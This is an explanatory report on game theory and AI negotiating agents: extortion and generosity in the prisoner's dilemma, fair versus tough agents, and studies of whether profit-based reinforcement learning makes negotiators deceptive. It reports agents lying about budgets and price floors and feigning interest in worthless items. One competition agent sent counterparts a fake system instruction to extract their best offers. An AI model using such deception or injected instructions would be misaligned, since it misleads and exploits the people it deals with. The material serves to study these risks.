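A generous strategy uses the payoff for mutual cooperation, 3, as the baseline. When χ is 3 and the players earn less than the baseline, the generous player, X, falls short by three times as much as its partner, Y. Against a permanent defector, the version later used in experiments would earn 0.69 and the defector 2.23. The defector would earn more by cooperating, so the strategy deters defection even though it never earns more than its partner.

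Press and Dyson thought an extortioner would succeed against a player who adjusts to whatever scores higher. A player who believes the extortioner might change has a reason to resist by defecting until the terms improve. But if the extortioner has fixed the strategy and "gone to lunch", resistance achieves nothing. An AI agent with fixed instructions is in much the same position as an extortioner whose strategy is fixed.

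### Why generosity wins in large populations

Extortion works less well once extortioners meet each other, because two extortioners earn 1 point each, while two generous players earn 3 each. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) showed the extent of this advantage when players copy higher scorers.

They first assumed weak selection, meaning that scores only slightly affect whom players copy. A generous zero-determinant strategy then resists replacement by any other strategy if

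1/χ ≥ (N + 1) / (2N − 1),

where N is the number of players. "Resists" means that a newcomer's strategy takes over no more often than it would by luck. In a large population, the generous player can lose almost twice as much as its partner when cooperation breaks down. With ten players the limit is about 1.7 times, and with two there is no room for generosity at all. The successful strategies are therefore only moderately generous.

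Simulations with stronger selection also favoured generosity. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every strategy based only on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times longer near the resistant generous strategies than expected by chance. In very small populations, however, extortioners were common. Each partner there is a large share of a player's competition, so holding a partner back helps the player more. This matters for AI if a market has only a few competing agents that deal with each other.

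A longer memory might remove the dependence on population size. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* identifies strategies with a three-round memory that resist replacement in populations of any size. But how well a strategy does also depends on its opponents. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies in thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every type of tournament.

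### Does extortion pay against people?

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 students each play 60 rounds against one of four programs. They didn't tell the students whether their partner was a person or a computer. The payoffs in euros were a tenth of the usual prisoner's dilemma values, so mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 per round.

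| Program | Value of χ | Program's average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly extortionate | 3 | €0.192 |
| Mildly extortionate | 1.5 | €0.208 |
| Mildly generous | 1.5 | €0.235 |
| Strongly generous | 3 | €0.237 |

As the theory predicts, the extortionate programs scored higher than their human partners and the generous programs scored lower than theirs. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones, because people cooperated with the generous programs in 68% of rounds and with the extortionate ones in 34%.

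In all four versions, a participant would have earned the most by always cooperating, but many refused to do so with an extortioner. When people cut their cooperation with the strongly extortionate program by 10%, they lost about 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9. Hilbe and colleagues see these refusals as punishment for unfairness. More than half of the participants said equality had affected their decisions.

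Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) suspected that people needed more time to learn and would punish a machine less. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, they used the two stronger programs with 256 students and varied the number of rounds and what they told participants.

| Rounds | Told the partner was a program? | Which program earned more? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | No | Generous |
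| 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 500 | No | Generous |
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate |

So extortion outscored generosity only in long games against people who knew their partner was a program. In those games, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 a round on the usual scale and the generous one 2.26. In the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, more than it could have scored through mutual cooperation. People cooperated with the two programs at similar rates, 68% and 65%.

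The formula implies that people earned about 1.65 a round against the extortionate program, compared with 2.75 against the generous one. Extortion therefore reduced the two sides' total earnings from about 5.0 to 4.6 a round, but the program took a much larger share.

Wang and colleagues think people demand less fairness from a machine. Earlier experiments found that people feel less guilt about exploiting a machine, and in this study they also seemed less willing to punish one that exploited them. If so, a machine that people know is a machine loses by being generous, because people can exploit it with less guilt and it gives up gains they would be less likely to punish. But the researchers told these participants that they faced "a fixed computer program", so they might have stopped punishing it because a fixed program can't respond. People might resist an AI agent for longer if they thought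 its owner would notice and change it.

### Paying the winner

A bonus for doing better than the partner can make extortion worthwhile even when the partner resists. Becks and Milinski tested this in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019). They had 102 students play 49 rounds against each other, not programs, with the same payoffs as in the 2014 experiment. In some pairs, one or both players could win an extra €10 by earning at least 10% more than their partner. The bonus was large, since mutual cooperation throughout would have paid each player €14.70.

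| | No bonus | One player could win it | Either player could win it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which a player cooperated | 55% | 35% | 35% |
| Rounds in which both defected | 24% | 46% | 45% |
| Earnings per round, before any bonus | €0.231 | €0.189 | €0.190 |

Players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players in pairs without a bonus, but more with the €10 bonus included. They also didn't become more cooperative when their partners retaliated.

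However, the comparison makes extortion look more successful than it was, because Becks and Milinski counted people as possible extortioners only if they earned 10% more than their partner. This leaves out those who tried and failed. Of the 18 players who were the only one in their pair able to win the bonus, ten reached the target. The fall in cooperation is stronger evidence because it includes everyone.

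The bonus works like the relative scoring of AI agents discussed earlier, and can make conduct worthwhile that would otherwise lose money.

Extortion can also be profitable when it is a stable outcome of the game. In *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) found that people tried to extort each other but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

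### Customers an agent cannot recognise

An AI agent can deter a customer from exploiting it only if the customer is likely to come back and the agent is likely to recognise them. Suppose the customer returns with probability w, the agent recognises a returning customer with probability m, and it cooperates with anyone it takes for a stranger. Failing to recognise a customer who exploited it then has the same effect as forgiving them. For tit-for-tat to deter both permanent and occasional defectors, w × m must be at least 2/3. Even if customers always return, an agent that fails to recognise them a third of the time cannot forgive any more often and still deter both kinds of defector.

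Customers can also avoid recognition on purpose. If new accounts are free, someone can defect, open another account and defect again, earning 5 every time. To make this unprofitable, opening an account would have to cost at least 2, the gain from cheating a cooperator.

An agent with no memory between sessions also can't respond to a customer's past behavior, even if the customer never changes accounts, unless the deployer's records supply that history. The records needn't be long, because tit-for-tat and zero-determinant strategies use only the previous round. Press and Dyson also proved that a counterpart with a longer memory gains no advantage over a player whose fixed strategy uses only the previous round. A note on an account that its last refund claim was false might therefore be enough.

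A longer record still helps in judging people. In the simulations of *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, players who inferred their partners' motives from past behavior often identified selfish partners after a few interactions. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* found that longer memory increases the share of strategies that sustain cooperation relative to those that sustain defection, provided the benefit of cooperation is large enough compared with what the cooperator gives up.

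Anonymous users are harder to deter, because the agent can respond only to how users behave on average. If a thousand people share an agent, one person's defection barely changes how the agent treats that person next time. If the agent becomes more guarded, it mostly penalises the other 999. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) studies a related problem, in which a player's experience with one partner affects how it treats another. It concludes that this crosstalk makes reciprocity harder to sustain and requires players to be more forgiving.

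With robotaxis, recognition works in only one direction. A driver like Rojas can recognise a Waymo and remember that the last one stopped for her. Unless the cars identify her and share data about her, each one treats her as a new driver, so only she can base her behaviour on their past encounters.

A persistent identity, such as a shopper's account with years of orders, makes generosity safer for the deployer. But it also creates the kind of long relationship in which a known program profited from extortion. Wang and colleagues point out that people can escape such a program only by ending the relationship. Shoppers can usually do that. Becks and Milinski asked their participants whether they would play with the same partner again, on a scale from 1 (very much) to 7 (not at all). Generous players in pairs without a bonus were rated 2.0 on average, while extortioners who could win a bonus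 their partners couldn't were rated 5.1.

The ability to leave protects people less if the other side can easily replace them. In one treatment of *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, some players could replace their partners. Players with this power who extorted their partners earned 27.1 cents, while their partners earned 16.1. Those who didn't extort earned 22.1 cents, as did their partners. An online marketplace that can easily find another seller has similar power over the sellers who depend on it.

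## Do tough agents earn more than fair ones?

A deployer who regrets a generous agent could replace it with a fair one, which asks for a roughly equal share and gives up no more than that. Or it could choose a tough one, which holds out for as much as it can get. Three measures of success matter here, and people often confuse them:

- **Share of the surplus:** how much of the gain from each deal the agent keeps.
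- **Deal rate:** how many of its negotiations end in a deal.
- **Return business:** how many counterparts come back.

Suppose every deal creates a surplus of $100. Some counterparts who reach a deal return to negotiate again, and those who fail to reach one never return. The percentages below are only illustrative.

| | Fair agent | Tough agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the surplus in each deal | 50% | 70% |
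| Negotiations that end in a deal | 90% | 70% |
| **Average earnings per negotiation** | **$45** | **$49** |
| Counterparts who return after a deal | 80% | 50% |
| **Average earnings per counterpart over time** | **$161** | **$75** |

The tough agent earns more per negotiation than the fair one but less than half as much over time. If counterparts returned to both agents at the same rate, the fair agent would earn more once that rate passed 32%, because an agent also loses later deals each time a negotiation fails.

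### A competition between AI negotiators

In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues ran a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for AI agents. The agents negotiated with each other 180,098 times. In the final round, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, as well as rental and employment contracts in which the two sides could trade concessions on different issues.

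OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored each agent's instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy for the other side's needs) and for dominance (assertiveness about one's own needs). An agent could score high on both. One of the researchers independently rated some of the instructions as a check.

Warmer agents reached more deals. Counting failed negotiations, they also claimed more value in price negotiations and earned more points in contract negotiations. Their advantage in contract negotiations came from failing less often, since they earned fewer points from the ones that succeeded.

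Estimates in an earlier draft of the paper, based on over 120,000 negotiations, imply that raising an agent's warmth from 25 to 75 increased its deal rate in contract negotiations by about 8 percentage points. The warmer agent earned about 30 points less per deal, out of roughly 1,800, but about 130 points more per negotiation when those that ended without a deal are included. However, warmth and dominance together explained less than 1% of the variation in any outcome.

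Dominant agents got better terms when they made a deal. In price negotiations, they also claimed more value overall, even counting negotiations that failed, though this advantage was not statistically significant in the earlier draft. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that dominance raises the risk of impasse, but they report a significant effect of dominance only on value claimed.

### Warm agents can still drive a hard bargain

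The competition doesn't directly compare fair agents with tough ones, because warmth describes an agent's manner more than the terms it offers. For example, an agent called Mr. Nice Guy scored 95 for warmth and 25 for dominance. Its instructions were to thank the other side in about every second message, but also to offer $0 for a table if the moment seemed right.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two more agents. The Art of the Deal was told to win by ruthless tactics, but it struggled to claim value because other agents routinely walked away from it. Therapist 2.0 was told to build rapport above all, but also to use what it learned "to get every drop of value you can out of this deal". It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and leaving its counterparts satisfied.

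If deployers keep whichever agent earns more, they could therefore end up with agents that are friendly but bargain hard. These would be harder to recognise than openly ruthless agents.

How well a tough agent seems to perform also depends on what the deployer measures. Inject+Voss, one of the best agents at claiming value, sent counterparts a fake system instruction to list their offers, including their best and final one, and promised that it would not see the answers. It ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction, which hurt its overall result because the competition also scored satisfaction. A deployer who looked only at prices would have considered it one of the best agents.

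None of these agents could win return business, because no negotiation affected a later one. The closest substitute is their counterparts' satisfaction, and warmer agents scored higher on it. The counterparts giving the ratings were also AIs, but in a separate check the ratings correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.58).

But the earlier draft suggests that satisfaction mostly reflected whether the two sides reached a deal. In successful price negotiations, ratings averaged about 5.7 and differed by only about 0.02 between the coldest and warmest possible agents. Higher satisfaction therefore adds little evidence that counterparts would come back.

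### Fair, selfish and altruistic language models

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) compared dispositions more directly. People talked with a language model before playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with it, and they cooperated more with fair agents than with cooperative ones. Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, reports that selfish instructions also produced less mutual cooperation than fair ones.

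*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* suggests that people may feel less obliged to return a machine's cooperation. This could explain why fair agents have an advantage over cooperative ones. An agent that cooperates unconditionally does nothing to create an obligation, while one that talks about fairness asks for something in return.

More cooperation from people doesn't necessarily mean higher earnings for the agent. In a single game with the payoffs used throughout, mutual cooperation earns an agent 3. A selfish agent that talks people into cooperating with probability p earns 1 + 4p on average, so it could earn more than 3 if p is above one half.

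Erlei's own experiments add competition for customers. They use a market for expert services, such as repairs or medical advice, where customers can't judge what they need. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and solving it is worth 10. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both.

Without rules to protect customers, a selfish expert always gives the cheap treatment. Theory predicts that competition will push its price down to 3. The customer then gains 2 on average and the expert earns 1. If one expert is instead visibly committed to giving the right treatment and charges 7, the customer and the expert each gain 3 on average, because the expert solves every problem.

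But if customers can't see the commitment, a selfish expert can charge 7 and still give the cheap treatment. A customer would then prefer the expensive expert to the cheap one only if they were at least 80% sure that the expensive one was honest.

The experiments followed a similar pattern. Human experts could delegate their decisions to a language model, and some could also choose its objective. Self-interest and efficiency (the largest total gain) were by far the most popular objectives. When customers could see the objectives, experts whose models were set to consider others' interests strongly outcompeted both human experts and those using self-interested models. When the objectives were hidden, the efficiency gains disappeared.

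Tough agents' earnings also depended heavily on who the customers were. Language models selling to people earned considerably more than human experts did, at the customers' expense. But when the customers were also language models and experts weren't liable for bad treatment, the two sides made no deals. Erlei attributes this to aggressive prices and distrustful customers.

### Hard instructions and stronger models

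Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI bargaining with real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. Each person had a $100 budget. Their agents then traded on Slack without consulting them and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees later exchanged the goods.

Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people, although only one run counted. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

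Some employees asked their agents to bargain in a friendly way, while others asked them to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". The table compares the estimated effects of using aggressive instructions and using the stronger model.

| | Aggressive instructions | Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of selling an item | 5 points higher (not significant) | 7 points higher (not significant) |
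| Price received by sellers | About $1 higher after adjusting for asking price (not significant) | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid by buyers | $0.56 higher (not significant) | $2.45 lower |

These amounts are meaningful because the average price in the market was about $20. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. The stronger model improved both the number of deals and their terms, while telling an agent to be tough had no clear effect on either.

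But the experiment doesn't establish that hard bargaining is useless. Before any adjustment, aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item. Anthropic attributes nearly all of this to their higher asking prices, but asking for more is a common way to bargain hard. They may instead have asked for more because they had better things to sell.

Employees also chose their own instructions, so those who chose aggressive ones may have differed from the rest in other ways. And the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that aggressive instructions saved buyers about $3 per item, which is more than they saved by having Opus.

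It's also unclear how far the advantage of stronger models extends. Stanford HAI's *The art of the automated negotiation* reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2% more in retail negotiations than they would have with an equally capable agent. But *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four language models and found that better models did not negotiate better. The models tended to fix on extreme positions within the range where a deal was possible, whatever their bargaining power.

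Project Deal also casts doubt on whether return business protects fair agents, because customers who don't know they got a bad deal have no reason to go elsewhere. People whose agents used Haiku got worse prices but didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a balanced deal, the average fairness rating was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

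### When it pays to be fair

How much an agent loses by being tough depends partly on what happens after a refusal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people with language models and with Bayesian agents, which use statistical estimates to choose their offers. The Bayesian agents earned the most, even though others often rejected their aggressive proposals. An agent loses little from a rejection if it can make another proposal or turn to someone else, but much more if the counterpart leaves and nobody can replace them.

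Toughness can also hurt the other side without helping the agent. In a small experiment in *Using Cognitive Agents to Train Negotiation Skills*, a program bargained a little more aggressively than people did. It scored about as well as human negotiators, but its 11 partners scored lower than people who negotiated with another human.

Replacing a generous agent with a fair one is therefore likely to be more profitable than replacing it with a tough one when failed negotiations are expensive and counterparts can compare terms, recognise fair treatment and choose whom to deal with again. A tough agent is likely to earn more from one-off price negotiations, especially if it can easily find another counterpart or if the people it deals with don't realise how much they are losing.

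Both sets of conditions can exist in the same business. MIT Sloan notes that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers. A supplier that sells to Walmart every year has time to learn how Walmart's agent behaves, and if it has other large customers, it can refuse bad terms. A small supplier that depends on Walmart may notice that the terms are bad and still have to accept them, like the players in the extortion experiments whose partners could easily replace them.

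## Does training for profit make negotiating agents deceptive?

A deployer can make an agent a tougher negotiator by letting it practise thousands of negotiations and rewarding it for the money it makes, without writing tough instructions. For negotiators, this outcome-based training is usually reinforcement learning, and an agent may learn from it to mislead people if doing so makes more money.

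### How the reward works

The simplest reward is the share of the surplus that the agent wins, with zero for failing to reach a deal. If a buyer with a budget of B pays a price P to a seller whose cost is C, the buyer's reward is

(B − P) / (B − C).

Suppose a buyer has $56 to spend on a bottle of cologne that cost the seller $23.24. The buyer earns a reward of 0.79 for paying $30, 0.49 for paying $40, and nothing for paying the full $56.

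In one common training method, the buyer negotiates for the same item several times and each result is compared with the average. Suppose the buyer pays $30 in four of eight attempts, pays $40 in two and gets no deal in the other two, for an average reward of 0.52. Only the $30 deals earn more than that, so training makes whatever the buyer wrote in those negotiations more likely and whatever it wrote in the other four less likely, even though the $40 deals suited both sides. If the buyer got the lower price by pretending it couldn't afford more, training reinforces the pretence.

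The risk of losing the deal limits the incentive to bluff. A buyer offered $35, a deal worth 0.64 to it, might bluff by insisting on $30. If the seller would either accept or walk away, the buyer gains on average only if the seller accepts at least 81% of the time. If the seller would repeat the $35 offer instead of walking away, the buyer loses nothing by bluffing.

The reward also doesn't depend on who the seller is. Each extra dollar the buyer pays for the cologne lowers the buyer's reward by about 0.03, whether the seller is honest, desperate or trying to exploit the buyer.

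### Feigned interest

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), an early case from Facebook's AI researchers, had agents divide books, hats and balls with a partner through written conversation. Each side had its own private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and neither scored anything without an agreement.

The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, but found that it compromised too readily. They then rewarded it for the points it scored, and separately let it plan ahead by simulating how a conversation might end. Some agents pretended to want an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later appear to compromise by giving it up.

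Lewis and colleagues point out that a model trained to imitate people is unlikely to write deceptive messages, because the people in their data were generally honest. An agent that chooses messages by expected reward is not limited in this way. Researchers still use the game to study how agents mislead each other about value, as in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025). Its title suggests that reinforcement learning can also reduce deception if the reward is designed to do so.

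The hardest bargainer combined training for points with planning ahead. It did very well against a simulated partner, but not against people:

| | Agent that imitates people | Hardest bargainer |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with a simulated partner | 88% | 94% |
| Deals with people | 77% | 57% |
| Agent's average score against people | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| People's average score | 5.8 | 4.2 |

These scores count failed negotiations as zero. Training and planning lowered people's scores by 1.6 points on average and did not raise the agent's. But a developer who looked only at the difference between the two scores would have seen a great improvement, with the agent moving from 1.1 points behind to 0.4 ahead. The machine penalty can't explain why people refused so many deals, because the researchers had told them that their partner was human.

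### A buyer that learned to pay less

The cologne example comes from *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, April 2026), which reports training a 30-billion-parameter language model to buy products listed on Amazon. The seller was a fixed, untrained copy of the same model and could not sell below cost. The buyer received the reward described above, with a penalty of −1 for offering more than its budget. The researchers trained it on 802 products and tested it on 128 others.

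Its behaviour changed in four phases over 60 rounds of training:

1. **Rounds 0 to 12.** The buyer stopped opening close to its budget and began making very low bids.
2. **Rounds 12 to 20.** The bids became so low that sellers often refused, and the rate of deals fell to its lowest point.
3. **Rounds 20 to 30.** The buyer raised its opening bids slightly and deals recovered.
4. **Rounds 30 to 60.** Opening bids fell again, but about 90% of negotiations still succeeded and conversations grew longer.

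Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion, and one example shows what this could involve. Before training, the buyer opened at $50 for the cologne, then told the seller that its maximum was $56 and paid that. After training, it opened at $10 and said its budget was tight. In its private reasoning, it noted that the seller's $35 price was within its budget, but it offered $30, said "I can go no higher", and got the cologne for $30.

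The claim was false, so by the standard set out earlier it was deception and not just hard bargaining. But many people would consider it an ordinary bluff, and training may not have caused all of it. The buyer's instructions included a sample reply in which the buyer cited a tight budget and offered $10 for an apple. The untrained seller also bluffed, claiming it couldn't go below $30 when its cost was $23.24. The study measured prices and deals but not honesty, so we can't tell from it whether training made false claims more common.

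Training made the buyer far more profitable. The table shows its share of the surplus and, in brackets, the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Buyer | Ordinary seller | Seller who begs | GPT-5.4 as seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.84 (92%) | 0.70 (77%) | 0.41 (75%) |
| Same model before training | 0.24 (73%) | 0.15 (59%) | 0.04 (61%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.44 (92%) | 0.42 (89%) | 0.18 (91%) |
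| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.33 (92%) | 0.29 (83%) | 0.13 (93%) |

The trained buyer closed fewer deals with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a stronger seller than any it had trained with, than GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V3.1 did as buyers. It still earned more overall, though probably by less than the paper reports. The paper gives 0.41 as both the buyer's share in successful deals and its average reward, but the average reward should be lower because a quarter of its negotiations failed and earned nothing. If the share is right, the average reward would be about 0.31, compared with at most 0.18 for GPT-5.4.

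### Empathy as a fault

Liu and colleagues tested resistance to emotional manipulation with the begging seller, which was instructed to act sad and desperate and to plead for a better deal at every turn. They say general-purpose models showed "artificial empathy" towards it, which they treat as a bias that profit training can correct.

Their own results show little sign of such empathy. GPT-5.4 took 44% of the surplus from an ordinary seller and 42% from a begging one, so pleading barely affected it. The trained buyer's share fell further, from 84% to 70%, though it still took more from the begging seller than any other model did. The general-purpose models seem to have bargained weakly with everyone, not just with desperate sellers.

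The researchers' attitude may matter more than the size of the effect. A buyer that pays a little more because the seller seems to be in need is giving some weight to the seller's interests, which is what benevolence means here. Such a buyer is also open to exploitation, because anyone can pretend to be desperate. The reward discourages paying extra whether the need is real or feigned. The simulated seller wasn't in need, so the experiment doesn't show whether the buyer could have learned to tell the two apart.

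### Measuring honesty before and after training

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) directly measured the honesty of agents bargaining over cheap groceries. The buyer had a maximum price and the seller a minimum, and a deal was always possible. In each round, both sent a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers varied whether both agents, one or neither knew the other's limit.

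GPT-5.2 rated each conversation on two scales from 0 to 4. On the honesty scale, 0 meant lying, 1 making a misleading but technically true claim, 2 only withholding information, and 4 being helpful even against one's own interest. On the credulity scale, 0 meant ignoring everything the other side claimed, 2 evaluating it critically, and 4 trusting it completely.

Models without special training already scored badly on honesty. When only one side knew both limits, that side's average score was between 1.0 and 1.3 for all five models tested. In another condition, a seller using Claude Opus 4.7 could have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread but claimed it couldn't go below $2.30, and sold the loaf at that price. *Evolving Deception* (2026) likewise reports that agents bidding against each other deceive by default.

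But misleading the other side didn't seem to help these untrained agents. When only the seller knew both limits, buyers using Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70% of the surplus and sellers 29%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues found the same pattern with all five models. The better-informed agent tended to concede towards the other's extreme opening price, and its misleading claims weren't convincing enough to prevent this.

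They then trained a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to maximise its own share of the surplus. They used two versions of reinforcement learning, GRPO and CISPO, which restrict each update differently. The table shows the changes when, as in training, the trained agent knew both limits and its untrained partner knew only its own.

| Role trained | Version | Price shift in its favour, as a share of the surplus | Change in its honesty score |
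|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | 0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | 0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | 0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | 0.47 | −0.72 |

Sellers trained with CISPO pushed the average price slightly above the buyer's limit, so buyers typically lost money when they made a deal. The researchers never rewarded deception and included a small penalty for moving away from the original model. They conclude that maximising profit was enough to produce dishonesty.

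### How much of this is lying?

Some of the fall in honesty scores may reflect harder bargaining rather than deception. The judge gives its highest scores to agents that act against their own interest, so an agent can lose points by becoming more selfish without making any false claim. Miceli-Barone and colleagues observe that the problem was mainly in the offers, while the wording stayed bland.

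In one example, a trained seller opened by saying it wanted a fair price that benefited both parties. It asked $7.00 for a bag of salt, although it could have accepted $4.52. The judge gave the seller 0 for the conversation, the score for an outright lie. The seller made no claim about its costs in that opening message, but calling $7.00 fair was arguably misleading.

Part of the fall in honesty may also come from the conversation rather than from what the agent learned. Untrained sellers scored about 0.1 lower on honesty when they faced a trained buyer and knew both limits. This drop is too small to explain falls of 0.35 or more, but it suggests that an agent's score depends partly on its partner.

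Profit and dishonesty were also less closely linked than they appear in the table. The researchers normally ranked the results of each group of negotiations and trained on the ranks. When they trained on the actual earnings instead, the CISPO buyer's price advantage fell only from 0.46 to 0.40, but the loss of honesty halved, from 0.36 to 0.18. With GRPO, honesty still fell by 0.30. Training for profit can therefore produce quite different amounts of deception, depending on a technical choice that a deployer might never notice.

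### When dishonest agents earn less

The sellers' dishonesty carried over to negotiations where it didn't raise their earnings. They had trained only in negotiations where they knew the buyer's limit. When neither side knew the other's limit, their honesty fell even further, by 0.74 with GRPO and 0.85 with CISPO. They got higher prices in the deals they closed, but their overall earnings fell by 0.10 and 0.28 of the surplus, presumably because they lost so many deals.

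Most real negotiations resemble this condition, since a seller rarely knows exactly how much a buyer would pay. A deployer that tested these sellers in realistic conditions would probably reject them for losing money, even if it didn't care about honesty. But if it tested them only in the training conditions, it could release an agent that was less honest and less profitable.

A single model also trained in both roles by negotiating against itself, which resembles a market where buyers and sellers use the same AI product. Prices mostly moved in the seller's favour rather than towards an even split of the surplus. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO.

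Training each side to earn more also led the two sides to reach fewer deals, which reduced their combined gains. The paper's main text reports a loss of up to 0.14 of the surplus. According to its appendix, the largest loss occurred when the jointly trained model played only the seller, and the loss was 0.08 when the model faced itself and neither side knew the other's limit.

### Does training for profit create suspicion?

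The buyers trained by Miceli-Barone and colleagues became slightly more trusting when neither side knew the other's limit, although an agent that learns to mislead others might be expected to learn that others mislead it. Their credulity rose by 0.11 with GRPO and 0.12 with CISPO, and the effect appeared in about ten separate training runs. This counts against any simple rule that agents trained for profit become suspicious.

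In the same condition, sellers' credulity instead fell by 0.40 with GRPO and 0.65 with CISPO. The drop may reflect suspicion, but a seller that simply refused to lower its price could also have scored as less trusting. The judge's instructions for a low credulity score mention an agent that "ruthlessly pursues their own interest" as well as one that is distrustful.

A seller that bargains hard may still believe an honest buyer's statement about a rival's price or a damaged product, but a suspicious seller would not. The experiment didn't separately test whether agents believed true statements, so it doesn't show which kind of seller the training produced.

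### Training against hard bargainers

Buyers trained for profit can be used to train other agents. In July 2026, largely the same team that trained the cologne buyer used versions of it to train a seller. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the seller faced three buyers with different hidden budgets. It could send only seven messages in total, so it had to work out which buyer was worth pursuing. Its reward was the share it captured of the gap between its cost and the list price.

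Training raised the seller's success rate with these buyers from 36% to 83%, and its share in successful deals from 0.05 to 0.70. It first learned not to sell below cost, then to close more deals at low prices, and only later to hold out for high prices. By the end, nearly all its deals were with the buyer who had the largest budget.

In one negotiation, the seller held out by telling buyers that it could not go below the $34.99 list price for a pushchair accessory that had cost it $18.75. One buyer raised its bid from $10.45 to $18 and then to $32.50, which the seller accepted. The seller's claim about its lowest price was therefore false, much like the cologne buyer's claim about its highest. Liu and colleagues present this as successful price anchoring, which means using an extreme figure to influence later offers. None of their main measures covers honesty.

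They also describe agreeableness as a liability in competitive bargaining and recommend agents that "prioritize utility over politeness". Companies that follow that advice will deliberately make their agents less generous. However, the trained seller also learned to use its messages more efficiently and to find the right buyer, so its higher profits didn't come only from conceding less.

When the researchers changed the market to five buyers with more varied behaviour, the trained seller closed 71% of negotiations, while one untrained rival closed 96%. The trained seller still had the highest average reward, 0.54, compared with 0.40 for GPT-5.1, the best untrained model.

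### Exploitation isn't necessary

These experiments suggest that training on results can make agents less generous and sometimes less honest, but they offer much less evidence that exploitation is the cause. The cologne buyer learned to bid low and misstate its limit while dealing with an ordinary seller that often gave in easily. It became tougher because that got better results, not because anyone had taken advantage of its generosity.

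The seller with three buyers is closer to the situation in the argument about exploitation, since it began as a weak bargainer facing opponents trained to pay as little as possible. But the researchers didn't train an identical seller against fair buyers, so we can't tell how much its opponents' toughness contributed to its behavior. To measure that, they would need to train copies of the same agent against exploitative and cooperative counterparts, then test both with the same new partners.

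If this kind of training became common, treating machines better wouldn't be enough to keep agents generous. An agent rewarded only for its share of the surplus would still gain by taking more from customers who treated it fairly.

The experiments also don't show that a company would profit from an agent trained this way. In all the recent ones, the agents negotiated with language models, and the trained models were much smaller than some of those they outperformed. The 2017 experiment was the only one here with human partners, and the agent's success in simulation largely disappeared when it negotiated with them.

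The reward also left out future negotiations with the same counterpart. With GPT-5.4 as seller, the trained cologne buyer earns about 0.31 per negotiation, and GPT-5.4 as buyer earns about 0.17. The earlier comparison of fair and tough agents assumed that only counterparts who reach a deal come back. Under the same assumption, if nobody returned to the trained buyer, GPT-5.4 would earn as much over time once about half of its own counterparts came back.

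## Do AI agents drift when they compete for customers?

Competition could make agents less generous even if nobody trains them for profit. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that companies and governments will adopt whichever agents help them beat their rivals, and that these will tend to be deceptive and have weak moral constraints. An agent that breaks the law when it won't get caught has all the options of a law-abiding agent, plus some profitable illegal ones.

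Hendrycks relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and individuals with certain traits must spread more than others. AI agents could meet all three, because companies use different agents, build new ones from old ones and keep those that do well.

### Natural selection or dog breeding?

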